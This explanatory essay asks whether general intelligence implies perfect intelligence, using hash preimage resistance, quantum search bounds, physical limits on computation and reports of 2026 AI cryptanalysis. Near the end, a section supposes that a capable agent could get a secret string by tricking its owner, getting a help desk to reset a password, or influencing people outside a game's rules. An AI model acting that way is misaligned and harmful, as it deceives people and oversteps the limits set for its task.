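# General intelligence and perfect intelligence: can a generally capable agent solve every cognitive problem?

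## What "general" and "perfect" intelligence mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well in a very wide range of domains, including domains that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the agent for. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses what to do, such as a person, a crow or a chess program. General intelligence comes in degrees. Perfect intelligence is the much stronger ability to solve every well-posed cognitive problem (one with a definite right answer) using only the time, memory and information the agent has. People easily confuse the two because in ordinary speech "general" can mean "broad" or "without exception".

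Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, distinguished general from perfect intelligence in "General intelligence", an article for the now-closed online encyclopedia Arbital.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets humans learn far more kinds of things than other animals can. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains roughly three times as large, yet they learn a much wider range of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans also built skyscrapers and discovered special relativity without an instinct for either. Yudkowsky doesn't define general intelligence by how it works, because that would assume a theory of it. He also grants that human ability is uneven, since people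 learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively easier.

The term is about learning, and it is comparative. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It (the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares), advises, "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. A variant of the algorithms behind AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go, played record-breaking chess and did well at Atari games. AlphaGo's methods are therefore more general than Deep Blue's, though they still could not drive to the shop for milk. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two newcomers to a town, one who memorises the routes she needs and one who studies the map. The memoriser may be quicker on her usual trips,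 but the map-reader is better at every other trip. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of this kind of generality.

The chimpanzee comparison partly holds up. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a large set of tests that Herrmann and colleagues gave to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees with a mean age of ten, and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on tasks about the physical world, but the children did much better than both ape species on tasks about the social world. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that these results did not support the hypothesis that humans simply have more general intelligence. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* cites some evidence for the other side, from studies in which children dropped a solution they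 had already learned for a more efficient new one more readily than chimpanzees did. This might mean that children solve problems more flexibly.

Toddlers have barely begun to learn, though, and Yudkowsky's observation is about what the two species can eventually do: no chimpanzee learns calculus. The Herrmann result casts doubt on a further idea, which Yudkowsky offers only for the sake of argument, that one central faculty in the individual brain explains the gap. Much of the gap may exist because humans are unusually good at learning from each other. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related point that what people describe as a single intelligence depends on institutions, incentives and transmission between people. The argument about perfect intelligence needs only the breadth of human learning, which is a fact under either explanation.

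Yudkowsky denies that this breadth amounts to an ability to solve every kind of cognitive problem. His first example is a human weakness that an AI might escape. Humans have to program with brain regions that evolved for seeing and hearing, but an AI that could rewrite its own code might give itself algorithms made for programming and easily write bug-free software. His second example is a problem that might defeat even that AI. Anyone can pick a long random string and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and apparently infeasible to reverse. A tiny program with the string in its memory can then produce the string that matches the hash, which may be impossible for every other mind in the physical universe.

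### Wide learning, universality and perfection

The claim that an agent is "generally intelligent" can have three different meanings. Yudkowsky means that the agent can learn a very wide range of things. A second meaning is universality in principle, where the agent could compute or learn anything computable (anything some program could produce) given unlimited time, memory and data. The most ambitious meaning is perfect intelligence, where the agent can solve every cognitive problem without extra resources.

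Much of the confusion comes from the order of two small words, "every" and "some":

- For every problem, some agent solves it. (∀ problem ∃ agent)
- Some agent solves every problem. (∃ agent ∀ problem)

The "for every problem" version is easy to satisfy, because for any question there could be an agent that only prints the right answer. A machine that replies "Canberra" to everything solves the problem of naming Australia's capital. The program with the secret string in its memory is another such agent, and nobody would call it intelligent. The "some agent" version requires one agent to solve every problem. It does not follow from the first version, just as every lock having a key does not mean that one key opens every lock.

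The gap between general and perfect intelligence has been proved in one setting. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a 2006 paper by Shane Legg, concerns programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each digit before seeing it. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Every sequence that a program can generate has a predictor that learns it, because the generating program can serve as the predictor. Even a very simple predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all 0s from some point on, however complicated the digits before that point are.

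But no program learns all of them. Take any predictor *p* you like and build a sequence to spite it, making each digit the opposite of *p*'s guess:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ)

For any computable predictor *p*, a program can generate a binary sequence that *p* gets entirely wrong, by running *p* and flipping each prediction. A second predictor that runs *p* and flips its guesses gets every digit of that sequence right, but the same method then produces another sequence that the second predictor gets entirely wrong. So no single predictor works for every sequence that a program can generate, even though each such sequence has some predictor that gets it right.

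Universality in principle has two parts, computing and learning. Universal computing is easy to achieve, since an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, and so could a patient clerk with unlimited paper. But the ability to run any program doesn't include a way to choose which one to run. Universal learning is much harder to achieve. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a universal predictor would have to converge eventually to correct predictions on all computable patterns. Such predictors exist as mathematical objects, but by the flipping argument none of them can be a program. An agent can therefore be a universal computer without being a universal learner, even with unlimited time.

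*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can solve any problem makes the definition either impossible to meet or empty. If "any problem" is unrestricted, it includes problems that no program can solve. If someone narrows the list until a program can solve everything on it, "universal problem solver" only means a system that is competent within a chosen field. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to define generality as perfection. It doesn't affect Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, which makes no claim about solving *all* problems.

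Majumdar's own proposal is to say "general" only relative to a stated family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. In his notation the generality of an agent *A* is

*G*(*A*; *B*) = E[ Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ],

where *τ* is a task drawn at random from the distribution, *B* is the budget of computation, memory, samples and time, Π is the agent's score on that task, and E stands for the average. The formula makes the difference between general and perfect easy to see. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent gets full marks on 999 tasks in every 1,000 and nothing on the last. Its generality is 0.999. Perfect intelligence needs Π = 1 on every task, and the average hides exactly the tasks that matter for that. Majumdar also worries about what he calls cliff sets, groups of tasks on which performance drops sharply and which a small shift in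 the distribution is enough to bring into play. An agent may look general under one mix of tasks and noticeably less so under a mix that is nearly the same.

### Why general does not mean human-level

People tend to equate "general intelligence" with "about as intelligent as a human" because humans are the only example we have. Yudkowsky thinks a mind could have the first without the second. Evolution added whatever general ability humans have to a primate that already had specialised abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting other primates, and human performance reflects both. So for all anyone knows, a mind without those specialised abilities could be weaker than a human overall and still learn far more widely than a chimpanzee. Such a mind would be unfamiliar to us and would not resemble an impaired person.

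Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so a definition based on them could include features that general intelligence doesn't require. To avoid this, *What General Intelligence Requires* proposes counting a feature as part of general intelligence only if a system without it would fail to be general across some non-trivial class of domains. Bipedal walking clearly fails this test. It is much less obvious how to apply the test to features such as language or a social life without a second example to examine.

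A mind could also be above the human level in some abilities and below it in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), which defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, predicts that AI systems will have this mix, sometimes within the same domain. If so, there may be no single answer to whether a quite general system has reached human level. Majumdar objects to using humans as the standard at all. He argues that humans differ in schooling, culture and tools, that there is no agreed list of tasks on which to score them, and that they fail at large-scale arithmetic that any calculator can do. He also denies that humans are general in any formal sense, a claim that needs separate treatment. His narrower objection, that "human-level" is a comparison with a particular population and so cannot serve as a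 definition, holds without that claim.

### Four ways a problem can defeat an agent

"It can't solve that" may describe quite different predicaments, with different prospects of a cure.

Sometimes no program solves the problem. A window on a computer has frozen, and the user wonders whether the program will finish eventually or run forever. It would be handy to have a tool that could inspect any program at all and answer correctly. No such tool is possible, however clever its author. Questions like this are undecidable: no program answers every instance correctly. (A particular frozen window may still be easy to diagnose.)

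For some problems, every program takes too long. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs. The player must move the stack from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The method takes only a few lines to write down, but *n* discs need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which for 64 discs is about 18 billion billion. A computer that printed a billion moves a second would need about 585 years to finish, and with ten more discs it would need about 600,000. Problems of this sort are called intractable, and faster hardware makes only a few more discs feasible.

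In other cases the necessary information is missing. Suppose two friends have dinner and the receipt shows only the total. No amount of thought or computing power can determine what each of them ate from the total alone, because many different dinners add up to the same sum. Someone would have to get more information, for example by asking the kitchen.

The agent may also lack a suitable method. Chess players can see the whole position, and programs have shown that superhuman play is possible. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that humans still cannot seem to learn to play as well as the best machines, at least within the time limits of the game. The obstacle is in the player, so a different mind can overcome it, as perhaps could the same mind after some rebuilding.

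Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) gives some support for sorting failures in this way. It groups several dozen impossibility results that bear on AI by mechanism. The "deduction" group contains Turing's undecidable problems and their relatives, and the "intractability" group covers problems that exceed physical limits on memory and computing power. Two groups involve missing information. In "indistinguishability", different causes produce identical evidence, as with the receipt, so more evidence of the same kind never helps. In "induction", the evidence so far fits too many hypotheses, but further evidence might narrow them down. The remaining group, "tradeoffs", contains results such as Arrow's theorem on voting, where several desirable conditions cannot all hold together. A request to meet all of those conditions is flawed, so an agent that cannot meet them has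 not failed at a well-posed problem.

Their survey has no group for the chess player's trouble because an impossibility theorem covers every agent of some kind, whereas lacking a method is a fact about one agent. Lacking a method is therefore the only one of the four obstacles that more intelligence removes by itself. It is also the easiest to confuse with the others, since a person who is stuck usually cannot tell whether a method exists.

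### A scale with an unreachable top

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (June 2026, later revised), sets out a three-level scale of intelligence. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This definition ties generality to human-level ability, the pairing Yudkowsky warns against. The paper adds that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", and that the first AGI will therefore be superhuman at many things from the start.

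The next level they define is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large groups of human experts across virtually all domains of human activity. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and an ASI that reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because without some such limit they could match any ASI by first building one and giving it the problem.

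The theoretical limit of general machine intelligence is what Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI, the agent with the highest possible average score over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's authors, devised this measure. No program can be this agent. Real systems can only approximate it from below, and brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each steady gain. Even with unlimited computation, the ideal agent is not perfect in the sense used here, because it does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. Genewein and colleagues say this themselves, and add that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular benchmark.

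An ASI falls short of perfect intelligence because it has to run on actual hardware. Genewein and colleagues write that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list in a table fundamental theoretical limits on any intelligent system. Some of these limits are physical, and others come from computational complexity. They also include a limit on how much any learner can extract from a given amount of data, and they cite work on the minimum energy that computation requires.

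Many computational limits are worst-case bounds, which concern the hardest inputs of a given size and leave open how often anyone meets those inputs. No tool can tell for every program whether it will freeze, but a tool could still be right about nearly every program in an ordinary office. By contrast, the dinner receipt problem has practically no easy cases, even for a superintelligence, because the total almost never settles who ate what.

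## Recovering a string from its hash

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Websites check passwords by storing only the hash of each one, hashing whatever a visitor types and comparing the two, so a thief who copies the database doesn't get the passwords directly. This works because the procedure is easy to run forwards and, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to run backwards. Yudkowsky gives reversing a hash as an example of a problem that perhaps no mind in the physical universe could solve unless it already stored the answer. His example needs some corrections, but it works well once they are made.

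### Inside SHA-256

SHA-256 belongs to SHA-2, a family of hash functions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted as a standard. Its hashes are 256 bits long, each bit a 0 or a 1. Two inputs that differ by one capital letter have hashes with no apparent similarity. In base-16 notation, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

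The procedure cuts the message into blocks and keeps eight registers, *a* to *h*, each holding 32 bits. The registers start at fixed values taken from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. Each block then goes through 64 rounds of mixing, and each round computes two sums:

*T*₁ = *h* + Σ₁(*e*) + Ch(*e*, *f*, *g*) + *K*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ

*T*₂ = Σ₀(*a*) + Maj(*a*, *b*, *c*)

Here *w*ᵢ comes from the message and *K*ᵢ is a fixed constant. Σ₀ and Σ₁ combine rotated copies of a register, Ch uses the bits of *e* to choose between the bits of *f* and *g*, and Maj returns the majority value of three bits. Each value then moves to the next register, except that *d* + *T*₁ becomes the new *e* and *T*₁ + *T*₂ becomes the new *a*. At the end of each block, the procedure adds to each register the value it held at the start of the block. After the last block, the hash is the contents of the eight registers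 joined in order.

Anyone with the message can undo a round by subtracting the same quantities, but someone with only the hash doesn't know the *w*ᵢ to subtract. A wrong guess about any part of the message also makes the later rounds wrong. So there is no known way to recover the message a piece at a time, as a burglar might with a lock that clicks at each correct digit.

An input that produces a given hash is a preimage of it. A function *H* is preimage resistant if nobody can feasibly find an *x* with *H*(*x*) = *y* for a given hash *y*. Cryptographers also want collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions are easier to find than preimages because the searcher can choose both inputs. A set of 2¹²⁸ random messages contains about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, enough for a good chance that some pair shares a 256-bit hash. Yudkowsky's example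 depends only on preimage resistance.

### Repairing the example

Yudkowsky specifies a "SHA-4096" hash, provided the algorithm turns out to be secure against quantum computers. He allows that another agent might look inside the program that stores the string, or trick the program into revealing it.

No standard called SHA-4096 exists. The fixed-length functions in SHA-2 and SHA-3 produce at most 512 bits. The SHA-3 standard also includes SHAKE256, which can produce output of any length, including 4,096 bits. But NIST claims only 256 bits of preimage security for SHAKE256, meaning that an attack should take about 2²⁵⁶ steps, however long the output. "SHA-4096" must therefore mean a hypothetical function whose security grows in proportion to its output length.

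Whether the secret string can be recovered also depends on its length. Suppose the string has 5,000 bits and the hash has 4,096. There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ such strings and only 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ hashes, so on average 2⁹⁰⁴ strings share each hash. An agent with unlimited time could list all the strings that match the hash and still couldn't tell which one the owner picked. Like the total on the restaurant receipt, the hash doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Even if the string has exactly 4,096 bits, there is about a 63% chance that at least one other string of that length has the same hash, assuming the function behaves like a randomly chosen one.

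A computer can recover a short string from its hash by testing every possible value. A random 40-bit string has only about a trillion values, so a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. This works no matter how long the hash is.

A random string of about 4,000 bits avoids both difficulties. The chance that another 4,000-bit string shares its hash is about one in 10²⁹, so the question almost certainly has one right answer, and there are far too many candidates to try. If the task is instead to name *any* string with the published hash, a longer string works too. The figures that follow use the full 4,096 bits, since the difference doesn't affect the argument.

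### The cost of guessing

If the function offers no shortcut, an agent can only guess a string, hash it and compare the result with the target. Each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching an *n*-bit hash, so the search takes about 2ⁿ guesses, or about 10⁷⁷ for SHA-256. The world's Bitcoin miners together compute very roughly 10²¹ SHA-256 hashes a second and would need about 4 × 10⁴⁸ years. The imaginary SHA-4096 would take about 10¹²³³ guesses.

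A quantum computer can do better, using a method that Lov Grover published in 1996. The machine holds all *N* candidates at once, each with a number called an amplitude, and the chance of reading out a candidate is the square of its amplitude. At the start every amplitude is 1/√*N*. Grover's method repeats two operations:

- Run the hash function on all the candidates together and flip the sign of the amplitude of the one that matches.
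- Replace every amplitude by its mirror image about the average, so that an amplitude *x* becomes twice the average minus *x*.

With four candidates, each amplitude starts at ½, and the flip changes the right one to −½. The average is now ¼. Reflecting about ¼ takes the three wrong candidates from ½ to 0 and the right one from −½ to 1, so reading the machine after one round gives the right answer with certainty. With a larger number of candidates *N*, each round adds roughly 2/√*N* to the right amplitude, and about 0.8 × √*N* rounds bring it close to 1.

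Grover's method therefore cuts 2²⁵⁶ trials to about 2¹²⁸, and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ to about 2²⁰⁴⁸. *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026) reports an estimate by Ben Mudie of the security company Tenable that a quantum computer making a trillion searches a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe for SHA-256, which is roughly how long 2¹²⁸ steps would take at that rate. A million quantum computers that divide the candidates between them finish only a thousand times sooner than one, because the number of steps each needs is still about the square root of the number of candidates in its share.

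Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum method can find a match among *N* candidates in far fewer than √*N* steps if it treats the function as a black box, feeding in candidates and reading what comes out. Their argument starts with a program that runs for *T* steps on a box in which no candidate matches. At each step, the program queries the *N* candidates in superposition, with squared amplitudes that add up to 1. Over the whole run these add up to *T*, so some candidate's total is no more than *T*/*N*. If the box is changed so that this candidate is the right answer, the program's final state changes by at most a small constant times *T*/√*N*. Unless *T* is at least comparable to √*N*, the program ends in nearly the same state whether or not the answer is there, so it cannot reliably find it.

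The theorem covers every program, including any that a superintelligence might write. For black-box search, more intelligence can't improve on the algorithm Grover published in 1996.

### Energy and the size of the universe

Whether these numbers are physically out of reach depends on which limit one uses. Under the best-known one, Landauer's limit, erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature (Özkural, 2015, *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*). At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, that is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. If each of 2²⁵⁶ guesses erased a single bit, the search would use about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of 17 million Suns.

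People often present this calculation as proof that nobody will ever search through 2²⁵⁶ keys, but it has a gap. Landauer's limit applies to *erasing* information, and a reversible computer erases none. It could hash a guess, note whether the result matches, run the calculation backwards to clear its workspace, and go on to the next guess, with no minimum energy use per step. Grover's method has to work this way, since the steps of a quantum computation between measurements are reversible. Even at one erased bit per step, 2¹²⁸ steps would need only about as much energy as a large power station produces in a hundred days. Landauer's limit therefore doesn't rule out a search of that length, though an actual machine would use enormously more energy.

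A limit on the number of operations is harder to escape, because it also applies to reversible machines. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how many elementary operations a computer can perform with a given amount of energy. In Özkural's summary, a one-kilogram computer with all its mass converted to energy could do about 10⁵¹ operations (Lloyd's figure is per second), and the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations, on 10⁹⁰ bits, in its history.

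| Length of hash | Guesses by brute force | Steps with Grover's method | Against 10¹²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ | both below |
| 512 bits | 2⁵¹² ≈ 10¹⁵⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ | brute force above, Grover below |
| 4,096 bits | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 10¹²³³ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ | both far above |

Yudkowsky's claim about the physical universe would be wrong if he had chosen SHA-256. At a rough 100,000 bit operations per guess, about twenty Earth masses of Lloyd's extreme computers could try 2²⁵⁶ strings in a little over a day. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and in practice SHA-256 is as safe as anything on the internet, but the obstacle is the scale of the engineering, not a physical limit. A 4,096-bit hash does exceed the physical limit, since even with Grover's method the search would take around 10⁴⁹⁶ times as many operations as Lloyd's total for the universe.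 Any ideal hash of more than about 800 bits would have been enough for Yudkowsky's claim, because Grover's search would then need more than 10¹²⁰ operations.

Lloyd's total covers only the past, so a civilisation that lasted much longer could do more computation. But it would have to exceed that total by nearly five hundred orders of magnitude, and no ordinary amount of extra time would be enough.

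### Holding an answer and finding one

Trying strings in order always solves the hash problem eventually, whereas no program solves an undecidable problem for every input. A program of about 500 bytes that already stores the 4,000-bit string solves the hash problem immediately.

The program's existence doesn't help anyone who doesn't already have the string. Only its output distinguishes the right program from others that print 4,000 bits, so searching for it amounts to searching for the string. Similarly, there are infinitely many messages but only 2²⁵⁶ SHA-256 hashes, so some messages must share a hash, and a short program that prints two of them must exist. Yet nobody has published a colliding pair.

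The owner of the secret avoided the search by choosing the string first and then computing its hash, which takes a modern computer well under a thousandth of a second. The small program that stores the string can therefore outperform a superintelligence on this one question, despite having almost no ability. If someone gives the program a different hash, it prints the same string and is wrong. The superintelligence could also choose a string and publish its hash, and the program's owner would be equally unable to recover that string.

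The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's distinction between general and perfect intelligence. Recovering a string from its hash is a well-posed problem with a short answer, and any laptop can check a proposed answer at once. Yet a mind can know everything about how the function works and still have no better method than guessing. Such a mind falls short of perfect intelligence, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with how widely it can learn.

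### What mathematicians have proved and what they assume

All of this depends on the function having no shortcut. This has been proved for a black box. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that fits on a page or two, so a clever agent can study how it works, and nobody has proved that doing so can't reveal a shortcut.

More generally, a function *f* is called one-way if a fast program can compute it, but every fast program, given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces *f*(*x*). A program is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, which is still an open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast program can solve, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers a fast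 program can check, given a suitable hint.

If P equaled NP, a fast program could answer questions such as "Does this hash have a preimage of 4,000 bits that begins with 0?", because a preimage is a hint that is easy to check. If the answer is yes, the agent writes down 0, and otherwise it writes down 1. It then asks about the second bit, given the first, and after 4,000 questions it has the whole string. So if P equals NP, no function is one-way, and proving that a one-way function exists would prove that P and NP differ.

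The converse isn't known to hold. P and NP could differ because some instances of some problems are hard, even if random instances, the kind that hashing produces, are easy. P and NP also concern how running time grows as inputs get longer, whereas SHA-256 has one fixed output length. A proof that P differs from NP therefore wouldn't guarantee that SHA-256 is secure, and a proof that they are equal might yield a method too slow to break it.

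The security of a real hash function is a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no fast method exists for recovering a string from its hash. The evidence for it is mostly that many people have tried to find such a method and failed. Hardness assumptions can be wrong, and in 2026 AI systems reportedly refuted a different one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis about satisfiability.

### Attacks on real hash functions

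Nobody has published a way to find preimages for the full SHA-256 or SHA-3 that is meaningfully faster than guessing. Cryptanalysts measure their progress on versions with fewer rounds. In 2012, Khovratovich, Rechberger and Savelieva described a preimage attack on 45 of SHA-256's 64 rounds. It needs about 2²⁵⁵·⁵ trials, which saves less than a third of the work. In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues produced an actual collision for 31 rounds of SHA-256. SHA-3 has 24 rounds, and published preimage attacks reach only a few of them.

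AI systems began contributing substantially to this work in 2026. In July, the AI company Anthropic reported two attacks found by its language model Claude Mythos Preview in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that was meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. This reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key in the small test version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. According to Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process a day after the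 announcement.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, repeats his earlier argument that if classes such as P and NP differ, then for some kinds of problem better solutions will come only from more hardware and never from higher intelligence. That is too strong. In the attack on HAWK, an idea helped as much as 67 million times more hardware would have. The attack still takes exponential time on larger keys, so it is compatible with P and NP being different. Yampolskiy also accepts that switching to quantum computing avoids most of the limits from complexity theory. It doesn't for black-box search, where it would reduce 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tries only to about 2²⁰⁴⁸, which is still hopeless.

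The second attack in Anthropic's report was on AES, the most widely used cipher, in a version weakened from ten rounds to seven. The model made the best earlier method, from 2013, 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Anthropic mentions gains of less than tenfold against two hash functions, SHA-1 (SHA-2's predecessor) and Poseidon, and reports no result on SHA-2 or SHA-3. A tenfold gain against SHA-256 would reduce the work from 2²⁵⁶ to about 2²⁵³.

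Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, attributes the greater damage to HAWK than to AES to how people design the two kinds of scheme. Public-key schemes such as HAWK need an orderly mathematical object that the legitimate user has a hidden way to reverse, and orderly objects may have undiscovered symmetries. Ciphers like AES don't need such an object, so their designers make them as messy as they can. Green adds that the HAWK attack used no new mathematics, but applied familiar tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

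Hash functions are relatively messy. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, describes his own hash function, BLAKE3, as essentially a long sequence of three operations: XOR (which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ), addition and rotation. XOR and addition each disrupt the patterns that would make the other easy to analyse. He argues that nearly all attacks on such designs are forms of differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker changes the input slightly and looks for statistical regularities in how the output changes. Researchers have looked for such attacks for decades, so he is confident that language models won't find a practical collision in SHA-3 or BLAKE3. If he is right, they should also be unable to find preimages, which is harder.

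As a designer, Aumasson has a stake in the conclusion, and his appeal to decades of scrutiny is the weaker part of his case. Anthropic's model at first declined to work on AES for much the same reason, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher, but it found an improvement after its operator told it to keep trying. Aumasson's point about structure is better. He names Poseidon as an exception because its design is algebraic, so one would expect an AI to make headway there first, and the evidence so far fits that prediction. Green is more cautious. He allows that AI systems might eventually make real progress on messy designs with entirely new techniques, though he sees no sign yet of the intuition that would take.

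Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, ran a more systematic test in *CryptanalysisBench*. They gave five language models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack, including 50 hash functions that had competed to become SHA-3 and lost. For each scheme, the model received the source code and had to submit a working program, which the researchers then ran against fresh secrets. For hash functions, the aim was to find a collision. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Each model also broke between 6 and 12 of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, at full strength. Some of the attacks were new, including one that recovers the full 128-bit key of the cipher SpoC.

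Those results show that models can find weaknesses that people overlooked, at least in designs that few people had studied. Neither SHA-2 nor the winner of the SHA-3 competition was among the targets, so the results are little direct evidence about either. A successful attack on one of them would at least be easy to recognise. For example, anyone could check a SHA-256 preimage in a moment by hashing it, whereas two researchers took nearly a month to check Anthropic's AES result, which nobody can run in full.

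In November 2026, social media posts claimed that an AI company had broken RSA, an older and very widely used encryption scheme. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic then released four papers on lattices. One describes a new quantum attack on the encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of such systems. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Neither the social media claims nor the papers concern hash functions. Mudie told reporters that there was no public evidence of AI speeding up the search for SHA-256 preimages, with or without a quantum computer.

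The physical argument about 4,096-bit hashes depends on the assumption that guessing is the best method. An idea like the one that weakened HAWK roughly halves the exponent. Four such halvings would reduce 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ to 2²⁵⁶, which is below Lloyd's figure for the universe. There is no known reason to expect even one halving for a well-designed hash, but no one has proved that four are impossible.

### Levin's universal search

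There is a curious method that, on paper, already inverts any function about as fast as the best possible program. Leonid Levin described it in 1973. It runs every program at once and gives a program that is *ℓ* bits long a share 2^(−*ℓ*) of the computing time. Whenever some program prints a string, the method hashes the string and checks whether it matches. If a program of length *ℓ* would find the answer in *t* steps, Levin's search finds it in about

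2^*ℓ* × *t*

steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2^*ℓ* depends on the program and stays the same for every hash to which one applies it. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors, and by that convention Levin's search is optimal. If a fast general method for inverting hashes exists, then people have had one since 1973 without needing to know what it is.

The difficulty here lies entirely in the constant, which doubles with every bit of the program. If a brilliant attack on SHA-256 existed and fit into 1,000 bytes, which would be short for such an attack, Levin's search would take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ times as long as the attack itself. The search would also reach the program that just prints the secret string, but that program is a little over 4,000 bits long, so reaching it would take at least 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps, which amounts to brute force with extra overhead.

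Özkural combines the doubling with Lloyd's figure to find how far such a search could ever get. His setting is learning, where the search is for a program that predicts some source of data, and the same formula applies with one more factor of two. Even if every program took only a single step, the whole history of the universe would allow

2^(*H* + 1) ≤ 10¹²⁰, so *H* ≤ 397.6,

where *H* is the length of the program in bits. A blind search can't count on finding anything longer than about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text. People write longer programs than that before breakfast.

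They can do so because they don't search blindly. Özkural concludes that learning has to be incremental, so that each new idea is a short step from ideas the learner already has. The model found the HAWK attack this way, by combining tools from the published literature. General intelligence depends heavily on such reuse, which works because problems in the world tend to resemble one another. Designers of hash functions try to remove every resemblance that an attacker could use. If they succeed, knowing the preimages of a million hashes doesn't help an attacker find the next one.

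### Getting the string some other way

Yudkowsky's exceptions, looking inside the program or tricking it, point to the problem's assumption that the agent has only the hash. In the real world, an agent that wants the string can use more than the hash.

He makes a similar distinction about Go. In Go as a logical game, only the position and the legal moves matter. An actual game takes place between players who have slept well or badly, in a building with telephones, with money or pride at stake, and all of these can affect who wins. A program that can only reason about legal moves can't use any of this. A more general agent could learn about the players and their surroundings, and the more kinds of things it understood, the more ways it would have to influence the result besides its moves.

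A secret string likewise has a physical history. A device generated it, it is stored in some memory, and usually somebody has access to that memory. The owner might reveal the string if given a plausible reason, or might have left a copy in a backup. The device's output might also not have been very random. If its generator could start from only 2⁴⁰ states, it can produce only about a trillion strings, however long each one is, and the 18-minute search works. Anthropic reports that its models found many flaws in cryptographic software, where programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly, before they found any in the algorithms themselves. Broad learning helps here because these methods draw on psychology, office habits and electrical engineering as well as mathematics.

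Often the agent doesn't need the string either. Someone can get into an account protected by a hashed password without recovering the password if the help desk agrees to reset it. A reset doesn't solve the problem that Yudkowsky posed, but it means one can't infer from the hardness of a stated problem that a capable agent will fail to get what it wants. That inference is safe only if the other routes are closed too, for instance because the owner generated the string properly, told nobody, and destroyed every copy after publishing the hash.

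## Satisfiability: a supposed limit that AI systems reportedly overturned in 2026

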